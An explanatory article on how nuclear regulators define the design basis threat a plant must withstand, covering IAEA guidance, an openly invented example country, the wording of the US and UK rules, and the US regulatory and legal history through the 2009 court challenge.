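# Design basis threat: how nuclear regulators specify the attacker a plant must withstand, and what happens when the attacker cannot be bounded

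## What a design basis threat is and what it promises

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. It specifies how many there are, what they know and carry, what help they have from insiders, and what they can do to the plant's computers. A government or its nuclear regulator writes the description. The operator (the company that runs the plant) builds and pays for protection to match it, and the regulator judges that protection against the same description.

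Regulators need a design basis threat (DBT) because nobody can judge whether a plant has enough guards, how thick a door should be, or whether a computer network is secure until someone has specified the attacker. A fence that keeps out a trespasser hardly slows a trained team with explosives, and it does nothing to stop someone who reaches the control network from another country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, describes the problem on its public *Threat Assessment* page as determining "how much physical protection is enough". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues non-binding security guidance to governments, likewise wrote in its first guide to the DBT, published in 2009, that confidence in a plant's protection is highest when the protective measures closely match the threat.

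### Definition and origin

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021 revision) defines a design basis threat (DBT) as the characteristics of the insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Engineers use the DBT to design a plant's protection, and evaluators use it to assess that protection. An insider is a person with authorised access to the plant or to sensitive information who could carry out a malicious act or help with one. An outsider can become an insider by taking a job at the plant in order to use the access later.

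A DBT describes what attackers can do without naming organisations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that gave the American DBTs roughly their present wording, explains that the range of attacks they can mount matters, rather than their identity, sponsorship or nationality. A DBT also leaves the choice of defences, such as fences and guard posts, to each operator, who works out how to defeat the attackers described at its own site.

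United States law contains two design basis threats (DBTs), both in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*. One concerns radiological sabotage, which *§ 73.2 Definitions* defines as any deliberate act against a plant or a nuclear transport that could directly or indirectly endanger the public through exposure to radiation, whether or not any is released. The other concerns theft or diversion of material that could go into a weapon: plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in uranium-235. It applies to quantities of 5,000 grams or more, but each gram of plutonium or uranium-233 counts as 2.5 grams, so two kilograms of plutonium are enough. Licensed operators, which American rules call licensees, must generally defend power reactors against the sabotage DBT. They must defend fuel plants that hold weapon-usable material in these quantities against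 both DBTs, but need not defend research reactors against either.

DBTs have been part of American regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. In *Why a Design Basis Threat?*, NRC official Robert Burnett (1988) recalled that the agency had concluded that certain plants needed physical security but knew of no credible threat to design it against. After studying the historical record and talking to experts on terrorism and crime, the agency made up a hypothetical attacker, with characteristics chosen to yield the desired level of protection when engineers designed against them. The DBT was therefore at least as much a standard for uniform protection as a forecast. NRC staff have compared it with intelligence reporting ever since, and they now send the agency's commissioners a written review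 every year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would replace many prescriptive security rules with performance criteria, though it still describes the regulations as a structure for protecting against the DBTs. The proposal was apparently still pending on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the same presidential order.

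### The model from safety engineering

The term "design basis" comes from safety engineering, where designers also have to limit what they design for. Legal Planet's *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012) gives the example of a building code under which a building should survive a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. For reactors, the NRC requires designers to consider the most severe natural events on record for the site and its region, and to add a margin because the records are short and imprecise. Designers must also allow for a stated list of internal failures, called design basis accidents, such as a broken pipe or a pump that will not start. The plant's safety systems must let the crew return the reactor to a safe state after any of these accidents.

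The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security* (2016) compares how the design basis concept is used in safety and in security. A design basis accident is a specified set of failures that the plant's design must handle, and a DBT is a specified set of adversary attributes that its security must handle. In both cases the regulator defines an event, the operator designs for it, and anything worse is called "beyond design basis".

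The resemblance to an earthquake is limited because an attacker can study the plant's design. If an engineer strengthens one weak wall, an attacker who learns of the change will go to the wall beside it, which the next earthquake is no more likely to strike than before. A saboteur can also arrange to disable a pump and its backup in the same minute, which seldom happens by chance. Past earthquakes help predict future ones in the same place, but past attacks are a poorer guide because people invent new methods. The IAEA warns that protection designed only for currently known threats might not work against future ones, and it asks governments to consider credible capabilities that no attacker has yet demonstrated.

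An attacker can also take advantage of an accident. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the ground around four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi to a depth of about 5.5 metres, and outside power did not return for nine to eleven days. On the fourth day about 650 workers temporarily left the site, including the team that controlled access to the plant. The National Academies committee knew of no security incident there, but it inferred that the flood and power loss had badly degraded the plant's security systems, and pointed out that an adversary could exploit a storm or a blackout in the same way. Because attackers can choose when to strike, a security planner cannot treat a flood and an armed raid as unrelated, as a safety engineer might.

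### The bounded-adversary assumption

The DBT method rests on a bounded adversary, an attacker whose capabilities are assumed to stay within limits that somebody wrote down in advance. The requirement has an exact form. Let A be the written set of attackers, s the plant's protection system, and c the confidence that the regulator demands. The operator must then achieve

P(s defeats a) ≥ c, for every attacker a in A.

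Nobody promises anything about an attacker outside A. The assumption is a separate claim that the attackers who actually come will belong to A, or that someone other than the operator will deal with any who don't.

The defence must work against every attacker in A. If it only had to work against the average attacker, an operator could make up for a weakness against one kind with extra strength against another, and an intelligent attacker would exploit the weakness. Beating the largest force in A does not guarantee beating the rest. The American sabotage DBT covers a single group coming through one entry point, several groups coming through several entry points, and individuals who each enter separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made clear in 2007 that a defence fails the rule if it works only against one group or only against several smaller groups. The IAEA advises against assembling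 an attacker from the most extreme traits of several different groups, and asks for combinations that could realistically occur together.

Regulators often state the required confidence c in words. American operators must defend against the DBT "with high assurance", which the public rule does not quantify. The requirement is also conditional on an attacker from A arriving. It does not specify how likely that is, which is why the NRC could write a DBT in the 1970s without any known threat.

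The National Academies committee describes the DBT as the upper bound, within the whole threat environment, of what the operator must protect against, and assigns everything above that bound to federal, state and local agencies. Outsiders most easily misread the DBT by taking this bound for the worst possible attack. The NRC does expect a plant's guards to fight a stronger force, with "a graded reduction in effectiveness", but it attaches no confidence level to this expectation, and operators do not have to plan for such an attack. A plant can therefore meet its DBT in full and still fall to an attacker outside A. People have long argued about how far out the limit should lie, and the method gives no way to settle the question.

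### Limits on capability, access and intent

A specification can define the attacker's limits by what they are able to do, what they can reach, or what they want. The IAEA characterises an adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities, and counts access among the capabilities. Access is worth treating separately because different people control it and different evidence supports claims about it.

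Limits on capability are the most familiar. The IAEA's model DBT is a form with blanks for the number of attackers, their weapons, the type and quantity of explosive, and their software tools, which may be standard products, malware or programs they wrote themselves. The authorities' entries are claims about the outside world that the operator can do nothing to make true. If a group arrives with twice the specified quantity of explosive, the limit was wrong. The only evidence for such limits is intelligence and past events.

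The operator partly controls what access attackers have. The same form has entries for the attackers' route (air, road, rail, water or underground) and for the position of any insider who helps them, such as a security guard or a maintenance technician. For computers, the insider may control plant processes as a normal user, an administrator or an outside vendor. If an operator arranges its locks and permissions so that no single technician can reach both of two cooling pumps, that limit is a fact about the plant that an inspector can check. The limit still depends partly on the attackers' capability, because a locked door keeps out only people who cannot blow it open.

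Limits on intent have the weakest support. They cover whether attackers want to steal or sabotage, whether they will kill, whether they are willing to die, and whether an insider would turn violent. These intentions have to be inferred, and they can change. The IAEA notes that staff can develop a malicious intention after years in the job. It also urges governments to be cautious about excluding a highly capable adversary from the DBT only because that adversary seems to lack a motive.

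The distinction between access and the other two limits matters in practice when software is involved. Instrumentation and control systems read the state of the plant and operate its equipment, and the IAEA lists them among the possible targets of a cyber attack. A program is part of the plant's control if its output changes what the equipment does, or what the control-room crew see and act on. An AI system that drafted reports on a separate office network would not be part of the control, but one that adjusted a valve or decided which alarms to show the crew first would be. The operator would have given that second system access on the first day, much as it does an employee, so the system would not have to break in.

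### Detection, delay and response

A protection system must detect attackers who come on foot or by vehicle, slow them down, and get armed guards to them in time. American rules define hardware for these tasks. An intrusion alarm detects an entry and alerts the guards. A fence counts as a physical barrier if it is at least eight feet high, including its barbed topping, and the walls, floor and door of a vault are there to delay someone breaking in. Delay helps only after detection, so the order of events matters as much as the hardware. Suppose attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to a cooling pump, and guards need five minutes to respond to the first alarm. If a sensor on the fence detects the attackers, the guards arrive with three minutes to spare. If the first alarm is on the pump-room door, when the attackers have two minutes of work left, the guards arrive three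 minutes late. These times also depend on the attackers' capabilities, since a door that holds for ten minutes against hand tools may hold for seconds against explosives. The IAEA therefore wants each attack scenario to state the attackers' likely path, the time they need at each barrier, and the probability of detecting them. A cyber attack can interfere with detection, delay or response, for instance by silencing the alarm.

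### What stays secret

The public text of the American DBTs mentions well-trained attackers, automatic weapons, vehicle bombs and help from insiders, but omits the number of attackers, the exact weapons and ammunition, and the size of the bombs. The NRC keeps those details in separate adversary characteristics documents, whose contents are either classified or Safeguards Information. The latter is a legal category for unclassified material whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of sabotage or theft. Only people with clearance and a need to know may see the documents.

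The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it withholds the details because they would be useful to attackers, and publishing them could make the protective measures ineffective. Someone who knew the exact limits of A would know how many people and how much explosive it would take to exceed them. But secrecy also means that the public can see what kinds of attacker A contains and cannot judge whether it is large enough. Several commenters on the 2007 rule called the procedure a secret rulemaking and objected that the agency had shown draft documents to the industry's trade association. The NRC replied that the association and the two states that also received the drafts had clearance and a need to know, and that the published text contained every legal requirement for operators. It considers the confidential documents guidance, which it can revise after a threat review without amending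 the regulation, provided the changes stay within the scope of the text. The force described by the same public text can therefore grow from one year to the next.

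## Writing the specification, step by step

The IAEA's 2021 guide sets out a procedure for deciding how many attackers a plant's guards must be ready for and what those attackers carry. The government first decides which agency does what. The agencies then assess the threat to the country's nuclear facilities, turn the assessment into one or more DBTs, use the DBTs in regulation, and keep all of it up to date.

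### Assessing the threat

No single agency knows enough to assess the threat alone. Intelligence services and the police know which groups are dangerous but may know little about reactors, while the nuclear regulator understands reactors but may know little about those groups. The IAEA also suggests involving the armed forces, customs, the foreign and interior ministries, and computer security centres. Operators help by reporting local threats and past incidents.

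The agencies collect intelligence, police records, reports of earlier incidents at nuclear sites, evidence from attacks on other critical infrastructure, and news reports. They judge each item by its source's trustworthiness and technical expertise, since an informant may sincerely report that a group can take over a reactor's computers without knowing what that would involve.

Analysts then describe each credible adversary under twenty headings, such as motivation, group size, explosives, funding, knowledge of control systems and local sympathisers. Some headings will stay blank for lack of evidence. The resulting national nuclear security threat assessment documentation is confidential and does not cover particular attack plans, which come later.

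### Turning the assessment into a DBT

A single authority chosen by the government now writes the DBT. It first identifies the targets where a malicious act could cause an unacceptable release of radiation, then asks which adversaries could carry out such an act. It may drop any that could not.

The authority has to ignore plants' existing protection when it makes this judgement. Otherwise it could leave a group out of the DBT because a fence would stop it, and the operator could then take down the fence because the group isn't in the DBT.

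The authority then considers what the remaining adversaries want. It may drop a capable adversary for lack of motive, but only after checking that a radiation release would not serve the adversary's known aims and that the evidence about those aims is good. It records the reason for every exclusion and reconsiders the exclusion if new information undermines that reason.

Next the authority sorts the remaining adversaries into types and groups their attributes into combinations that could really occur together. It may label the types "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but it defines them by their attributes.

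The authority then adjusts the attributes for policy reasons. It may raise them to allow for poor intelligence or future growth in the threat, or to reassure the public and neighbouring countries. It may also lower them because of the cost of protection, though how far cost should lower them has long been disputed. After these adjustments, the numbers in a DBT are no longer intelligence estimates and may be higher or lower than what the analysts found.

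Finally, the authority tailors the attributes to the location, design and local threats of particular sites. It asks other agencies and affected parties for comments, makes the final decision itself, and issues the DBT.

### An invented example

Suppose that a country called Kestria has one nuclear power plant, beside a river, and needs its first DBT. Everything about Kestria is invented, including the numbers. Its threat assessment describes five adversaries:

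- A separatist group has 14 armed members. Eight of them raided an army depot last year in two teams, with automatic rifles and 20 kilograms of explosive, and three fought until they were killed. The group has since stolen 400 kilograms of explosive from a quarry and threatened to black out the capital. One member used to work at the plant as a contractor and still has friends there. The evidence is good.
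- A gang of six robs cash vans with rifles and cutting tools. It wants money and always plans an escape. The evidence is good.
- A protest movement can bring 40 unarmed people over a fence. It announces its actions in advance. The evidence is good.
- A hacking group entered a water company's control system with a password stolen from an equipment supplier, and left without doing damage. Nobody knows its size or purpose, and the evidence is poor.
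- A hostile neighbour has missiles and combat aircraft. The evidence is good.

The authority drops the protesters because they have neither the tools nor the knowledge to disable the plant's cooling, even if they were standing next to the pumps. Expecting the fence to keep them out would not have been a valid reason to drop them.

The gang could probably fight its way to a pump, but it would gain nothing from a release of radiation, and the fuel is too heavy and radioactive to steal. The authority drops the gang from the specification and notes that it must reconsider if the gang starts working for the separatists.

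The authority keeps the hackers in because they have broken into a control system before, and poor evidence about their purpose is no reason to assume they are harmless. It leaves out the neighbour's armed forces, despite their ample capability, because the government makes its own army responsible for defending against them.

The authority then fills in a short table, modelled on the IAEA's blank form.

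| Attribute | Armed group | Remote intruders | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Sabotage | Sabotage | Nobody could carry the fuel away, so theft is left out |
| Number | 10, in one or two teams | 3 | Armed group: a compromise, explained below. Intruders: a guess |
| Willing to kill and to die | Yes | Not applicable | Three raiders fought to the death |
| Weapons | Automatic rifles | None | Used at the depot |
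| Explosive carried by hand | 20 kg | None | Used at the depot |
| Vehicle bomb | 400 kg in a truck | None | Never tried, but the group has the explosive |
| Route | Road or river | Supplier's maintenance connection | The site has a road and a landing stage but no railway |
| Knowledge | Position of the pumps | Make of the control system | A former contractor; the water company uses the same make |
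| Inside help | One employee, who opens a door | None | The contractor's friends at the plant |
| Persistence | One attack | Repeated attempts over a year | The hackers can retry at little risk |

The number of armed attackers depends partly on policy. The evidence from the depot raid supports eight. A cautious official would write 14, the group's full strength, but the finance ministry objects that the plant would need 50 percent more guards. The authority settles on ten, although no past attack was that size and the group could send more. It records that the police must deal with a larger force.

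The vehicle bomb is the kind of undemonstrated capability that the IAEA wants governments to consider. If Kestria also had a research reactor far from any river, the authority would remove the water route from that site's table.

A mock attack team could act out most of the armed group's column as it stands. The remote intruders' column is less useful because two testers could read "make of the control system" and disagree about whether the intruders know enough to stop a pump.

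### Simpler threat statements and two styles of regulation

Hospitals in Kestria also treat cancer with strong radioactive sources. A thief could injure people with one but could not cause a reactor accident, and few hospitals could design a defence from a confidential list of attackers. For cases like this, a government can write a representative threat statement, which describes typical adversaries for a whole class of material or sites. The authority prepares it much as it would a DBT, but less rigorously and without tailoring it to each site.

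The two documents usually go with different styles of regulation. Under performance-based regulation, the regulator gives the DBT to the operator. The operator works with the regulator to develop credible attack scenarios, designs protection that defeats them, and describes the design in a security plan. The plant can run once the regulator has evaluated and approved the plan.

Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator works out the scenarios itself from the representative threat statement, chooses the protective measures, and orders operators to install them. A hospital might have to fit a certain type of door and alarm without seeing the threat information. A government can combine the two styles, for instance by using performance-based rules for reactors and prescriptive ones for hospitals.

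Prescriptive rules require less expertise from operators and are easy to inspect. But an operator can install everything the rules require and still have a site that the expected attacker could defeat, because the rules were not written for that site. A DBT lets the operator fit the defence to the site, but requires more money and skill from both the operator and the regulator.

The IAEA asks governments to consider a DBT for theft of the most sensitive nuclear material and for sabotage that could have serious radiological consequences. It suggests considering one for lesser hazards too if an adversary is known to intend an attack, if a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown, or if the threat assessment is too uncertain. By that standard, a report that the Kestrian gang planned to steal radioactive sources from hospitals would be a reason to reconsider the simpler approach.

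### Reviews and the changes since 2009

The IAEA suggests reviewing the threat assessment and the DBT about every 12 to 18 months. A change in the law, a new type of facility, or a request from an operator can prompt an earlier review, as can an attack anywhere in the world that changes the perceived threat. The review does not have to lead to a revision.

Some threats require a response before a review can be completed. The IAEA advises governments to set up a channel for warning operators quickly, and to agree in advance on a series of alert levels, each requiring operators to add security measures.

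The 2021 guide replaced the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009). The older guide had three phases for writing a DBT: screening the threats, translating them into representative attributes, and modifying these for policy. The new guide makes tailoring to individual sites a separate task. The list of adversary attributes has grown from fifteen headings to twenty, with additions such as persistence and planning skill. The entry on computer skills, once brief, now includes knowledge of control systems, reverse engineering and ways of hiding an attack's origin. The blank form is also new, and the "alternative threat statement" has become the representative threat statement.

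The older guide set a second threshold above the DBT, marking the strongest threat the country would plan any protection against. The government was mainly responsible for threats between the two thresholds, and nobody developed protection specifically for threats above the upper one. The 2021 guide has only one threshold and gives the government the main responsibility for everything above it. This is simpler, but it no longer makes clear that the government's planning also has a limit.

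### The American text, clause by clause

The United States publishes the wording of its DBTs. In July 2026 the online regulation, the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, still had the wording of the 2007 rule. The sabotage DBT begins with an external attack, which may use violence, stealth or deception, including diversions. The attackers may be a single group, several groups, separate individuals, or a mixture of groups and individuals. Lettered clauses then describe them.

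**Training and dedication.** The attackers are well trained, including in military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know enough to identify the equipment or locations they need to attack. A defence therefore cannot rely on them to retreat under fire or lose time searching for their targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added the quoted phrase in 2007, but said it had assumed this level of dedication since the first DBTs.

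**Inside help.** Knowledgeable insiders may give information, take an active part in the attack, or both. The old text referred to "a knowledgeable individual", and the NRC removed the singular so that it could specify more than one insider.

**Weapons.** The attackers have "suitable weapons", including hand-held automatic weapons that have silencers and are accurate at long range. These are now only an example, but before 2007 the phrase was "up to and including" such weapons, which made them the upper limit.

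**Equipment.** The attackers can carry incapacitating agents, so the plant's armed responders must have gas masks. The attackers can also carry explosives to break in or to destroy parts of the plant or its security system.

**Vehicles.** The attackers can use land and water vehicles to bring themselves and their equipment close to vital areas, which contain the plant equipment a saboteur would most want to reach. In the old text, the attackers had only a four-wheel-drive land vehicle.

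Four more items follow the description of the external attack. One is "an internal threat", which covers insiders acting without an outside force. Two are vehicle bombs, one on land and one on water, either of which can be coordinated with an armed assault. The boat bomb and the coordination were new in 2007. The last item is "a cyber attack", which the NRC added after asking for public comments on its draft. The NRC said such an attacker could alter or destroy data and programs, lock out users, and stop computers and the equipment they control.

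The theft DBT has almost the same wording, and the NRC regards the legal requirements in the two texts as the same. The differences are in the confidential documents.

### A public rule without numbers

The numbers are in the confidential adversary characteristics documents. Two accompanying regulatory guides, one for sabotage and one for theft, explain how operators can comply and are also confidential.

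The NRC can make confidential revisions only within the scope of the public text, which helps explain the 2007 changes. The NRC widened that scope by deleting "up to and including", "four-wheel drive" and the reference to a single insider.

Industry commenters asked the NRC to incorporate the confidential documents into the rule by reference, so that they would have a say when the details changed. The NRC refused, because it wanted the documents to remain guidance and because incorporation might force their disclosure. It did agree that a change in the documents prompted by a new threat should come with a documented evaluation. The legally binding rule therefore leaves out the numbers, which are in documents that are not enforceable by themselves. The operator's security plan, which the NRC reviews and approves, combines the rule's requirements with the numbers.

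### The United Kingdom and Brazil

The British government publishes much less. In 2002 a minister told Parliament that the DBT was classified and that he could give no further details (Hansard, 2002). *The Threat* (2022), the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, describes the DBT as a series of planning assumptions about terrorists and other adversaries. A government department distils these assumptions from the threat assessments of several departments and agencies, and marks the DBT SECRET. According to later guidance from the regulator, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero now does this.

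The name has varied. A 2020 public security report for the UK HPR1000, a reactor design then under review in Britain, lists "Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities (Planning) Assumptions" and a separate cyber DBT.

British statute does not explicitly require operators to use the DBT, but the regulator treats its use as a condition for approving a security plan. The DBT covers threats that the operator must defeat and others for which the State is responsible. Operators do not have to defeat the second kind, but they must consider how to limit the damage from them. Some sites have nowhere suitable to store the DBT, which is classified SECRET, and must arrange to read it elsewhere, perhaps at a neighbouring site.

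*The Impact of Implementing the Design Basis Threat Concept* (Garcêz, Lima and colleagues, 2025), written by a group mostly from Brazil's nuclear regulator, describes how the country's operators planned security without a DBT. Each operator estimated its own threat, without common criteria, and used the estimate to decide how much protection its site needed. Prescriptive rules also treated high-risk and medium-risk sites alike. According to the paper, both practices can leave sites with too little protection.

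Under one proposal for Brazil, intelligence agencies would write a National Threat Report and the government would define the threat for the most important sites. The work would have four phases: agreeing on a plan and a list of sites, identifying the threats, writing attack scenarios and performance requirements, and reviewing the results. Brazil would keep some prescriptive rules and add performance requirements.

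The case for common criteria is strong, since an operator that estimates its own threat also decides how much it must spend. The claim that the change would have no economic impact on the State or operators is harder to believe. If some sites have too little protection now, somebody will have to pay for more, and the IAEA expects a DBT to require more resources from both the regulator and the operator.

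### How the procedure goes wrong

The NRC relied heavily on the record of past attacks when it set the size of the attacking force after September 2001. Its staff analysed the group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, including the few very large ones. They also studied terrorist training manuals and the small number of known attacks on protected facilities.

Even counting the attackers took judgement. Nineteen hijackers took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. One official American report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. An analyst could therefore record either four attacks by about five people each or one attack by nineteen. Some commenters wanted the DBT to include a number of attackers comparable to that of 11 September. The NRC disagreed, citing its wider analysis.

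A short record is also a poor guide to the largest attack still to come. Suppose that a country has records of N attacks on guarded sites, all of different sizes, and that the next attack follows the same pattern. Each of the N + 1 attacks is then equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the next one exceeds everything on record is

1 / (N + 1).

With nine past attacks, the chance is one in ten. The real chance may be higher, because attackers who learn how many guards a site has can bring more people.

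Methods of attack raise the same difficulty. The NRC explained in 2007 that its staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. This standard covers more than past attacks, but it keeps out of the DBT the unlimited number of attacks that people can only imagine. It can miss a new method if nobody has discussed it where an intelligence service could hear.

A DBT also goes out of date. In April 2003, more than 19 months after the September 2001 attacks, the NRC issued orders that strengthened the American DBTs. The revised regulation took effect in April 2007. The orders bound plants in the meantime, and the NRC had required other security measures in February 2002. Still, this case shows that revising a DBT can take longer than the interval the IAEA suggests between reviews.

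The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, advises sites to carry out a new vulnerability assessment whenever the DBT changes. Operators must then fix any weakness it finds. Until that is done, a plant may satisfy its approved plan but be unprepared for the threat that prompted the revision. British inspectors therefore expect operators to follow current threat intelligence as well as the DBT.

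Finally, a DBT can be too vague to test. Until 2007 the American sabotage DBT described an attack by "several persons", and the theft DBT one by "a small group". The NRC called these phrases highly subjective. Its draft replacement described a force operating as "one or more teams". Commenters pointed out that an operator could read "or" as a choice, prepare for a single team, and claim to have complied. The NRC did not concede that the phrase was ambiguous, but replaced it with the present list of arrangements, all of which operators must cover.

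An entry should be specific enough that two evaluators, working separately from the same document, would stage roughly the same attack. "Ten people with automatic rifles" nearly meets this standard. "A cyber attack" does not, and neither does "an internal threat", which replaced a slightly more specific phrase about an insider who could be an employee in any position. The confidential documents may supply the missing detail, but outsiders cannot check.

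## Deciding how strong an attacker the operator must defeat

Intelligence analysts can tell a regulator that twenty trained people might attack a reactor, but the regulator must still decide whether a power company should have to employ enough guards to defeat them. That decision is about money and responsibility, so intelligence can't settle it. The United States has changed how strong an attacker operators must defeat several times since the 1970s. It has a long public record of the arguments, partly because opponents took the regulator to court.

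### How the American limit moved

In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a ruling on the 2007 rule, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court traces the American DBT to a February 1977 rule on sabotage of power reactors, two years before the date the NRC usually gives. The 1977 rule, which the NRC adopted on its own initiative, covered attackers with hand-held weapons and possibly some inside information.

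Outside experts reported that the confidential figure for the 1990s was three attackers and one passive insider, who would give them information but take no part in the attack. The public wording of the time was vague enough to be consistent with that figure, but also with four or five attackers.

The NRC's next addition to the DBT, in 1994, was a four-wheel-drive vehicle that attackers could use both for transport and as a bomb. It followed two incidents in 1993. In February a man drove a car through a gate at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC also ordered operators to install barriers, mainly to stop a vehicle from driving into the plant's protected area. It thought that barriers in the right places would also protect against a bomb.

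The NRC had to decide whether the law already required plants to defend against vehicle bombs. The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection" but does not define the term. In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, an appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost when it asks for anything more. In 1994, the NRC decided that defending against vehicle bombs went beyond adequate protection, calling the change "a matter of prudence", and therefore compared its costs with its benefits.

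After September 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued emergency orders on three dates, ending with the April 2003 revision of the design basis threat. The NRC later summarised the orders as requiring operators to strengthen their guard forces, add patrols, posts and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant, screen employees more thoroughly, and coordinate better with the police and the military.

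In August 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the DBTs by regulation and to consider twelve factors, beginning with the events of 11 September. Five more concerned who might attack and how: several coordinated teams with many members, help from several employees, attackers willing to die, attackers who know the plant well, and attacks by water or air. The NRC also had to consider large explosives and modern weapons, cyber and biochemical threats, and long-lasting fires. The remaining three factors were attacks on spent fuel shipments, theft of nuclear material, and the quality of emergency planning.

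The law required the NRC to consider these factors, but the agency pointed out that it did not have to include any of them in the rule. The 2007 rule included several of them but not attacks from the air. The NRC also said the new rule redefined the security needed for adequate protection. Defending against a truck bomb, which had been an optional extra in 1994, was now part of the legal minimum.

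### The private-guard-force test

The NRC explained in 2007 that the DBT contains the attackers against whom a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend". The NRC can therefore exclude an attack it considers credible because a company's guards could not reasonably be expected to defeat it.

The strength of a private force, however, depends on how much its owner spends. Let b be a plant's security budget, and D(b) the set of attackers that the plant can defeat with the required confidence if it spends b well. The test requires the DBT, the set A, to lie inside D(b). But D(b) grows with b, so the test does not determine A until somebody has chosen b. For example, a company might beat five attackers with 15 guards on duty and fifteen attackers with 40. Both are private forces, so specifying that the force is private does not settle which size is right.

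The law bars a power company from buying some weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, however large its budget. But these restrictions can change. In 2023 the NRC completed a rule that lets operators apply for weapons, such as machine guns, that private guards could not otherwise have.

Kestria's authority could record that it had set a lower number of attackers because of cost, but an American commissioner cannot openly do the same, because the 1987 ruling excludes cost from decisions about adequate protection. A commissioner can still ask what is reasonable to expect of a private company, which is hard to answer without some idea of what the company can afford. Cost can therefore influence the limit without anyone having to state an amount.

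The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found signs of this in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), its review of the April 2003 revision. GAO considered the process generally logical and well defined. NRC analysts had studied intelligence on terrorists' weapons and tactics and recommended changes to the DBT, but they also collected the industry's comments on their drafts. After the industry's trade association objected to some of the proposed weapons, the analysts removed some of them. GAO concluded that this made it appear that the industry's view of what it could feasibly defend against had shaped the DBT.

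The commissioners then made further cuts, removing two weapons that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use against an American plant. Their voting records showed that they had applied different criteria and some had emphasised the cost or practicality of the defence. The commission had no written criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to do. GAO recommended that it develop some, and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

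The voting records are better evidence than the sequence of drafts because they show directly that the commissioners who set the limit disagreed about what the test meant. The analysts may have dropped a weapon from a draft because the industry gave them a good technical reason, and an outsider cannot distinguish that from giving in to pressure. Written criteria would have made it possible to check whether the commissioners treated a rifle, a rocket launcher and a truck bomb in the same way, though someone would still have had to decide how much protection to demand.

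### Enemies of the State

American rules also exclude some attackers because of who they are. Under section 50.13 of the NRC's regulations, an operator does not have to protect its plant against attacks or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person", or against the effects of American weapons used in the country's defence.

The exclusion dates from the 1960s, when critics of a planned reactor in Florida raised the danger of missiles from Cuba. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to make the company design for them, and an appeals court upheld the new rule in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The Ninth Circuit quotes the two reasons the *Siegel* court accepted, that designing a reactor to withstand the whole modern arsenal was not practicable, and that the risk of enemy attack "is shared by the nation as a whole",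 so the country's defence forces are the basic safeguard.

The words "or other person" arguably cover a terrorist group at war with the United States, and on that reading operators would not have had to defend against the attackers who worried the NRC most. Industry representatives objected on similar grounds in 1994 to defending against vehicle bombs, and the NRC rejected the argument because a company can build a vehicle barrier much more easily than it can stop a missile. The NRC rejected the argument again in 2007 because the DBT depends on what attackers can do, not on who they are.

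In practice, the NRC applies an exclusion about the attacker's identity as though it were about capability. Five foreign commandos with rifles could fall within the DBT, while a cruise missile would not. Tests based on identity and capability usually give the same result, because governments own most of the weapons that a guard force could not resist. The results differ when a government sends a small team, or when a small group obtains a government's weapon. The NRC's proposed rule (2026) refers to the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors", which describes the typical attacker but is in tension with the 2007 position that sponsorship does not matter.

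### The petition and the lawsuit

In July 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Californian campaign group, filed petition PRM-73-12, asking the NRC for a much stronger DBT. The group wanted plants to be able to defeat a force that matched the terrorists of 11 September in numbers, teamwork, planning and willingness to die, with a margin of safety. It also asked for "beamhenges" to be built around each plant's most important buildings. These were rings of steel beams with cables and netting strung between them to break up an airliner before it hit. The attorneys general of seven states wrote in support.

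The NRC granted part of the petition in its new rule but refused to require the shields. It argued that other federal agencies were responsible for actively defending plants against air attack, as they were for every other commercial building in the country. It said that hijackers were better stopped at the airport or in the aircraft, and that if an aircraft got through, the operator's emergency measures would limit the damage.

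The evidence about aircraft was mixed. Government and private studies after September 2001 found that the plants had not been designed to withstand the crash of a large airliner, and that some safety equipment stood outside the hardened buildings. In the worst case, a crash could lead to a meltdown, but only if several other things also failed. The NRC then studied a few plants in detail and reported that a crash was unlikely to cause core damage together with a release of radioactivity that could harm the public. The likelihood of core damage alone could be higher than the likelihood of both together, and the NRC did not publish either figure.

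The advocacy groups Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the State of New York challenged the rule in court, with California's support. Public Citizen argued that the NRC had used a flawed idea of reasonableness to keep the assumed number of attackers low, had unlawfully refused to require air defences, and had improperly relied on secret information. In July 2009 the court ruled for the NRC, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. Courthouse News reported that the judges accepted the agency's position that guards cannot be expected to engage every threat. The judges also repeated the principle from earlier cases that adequate protection does not mean absolute protection.

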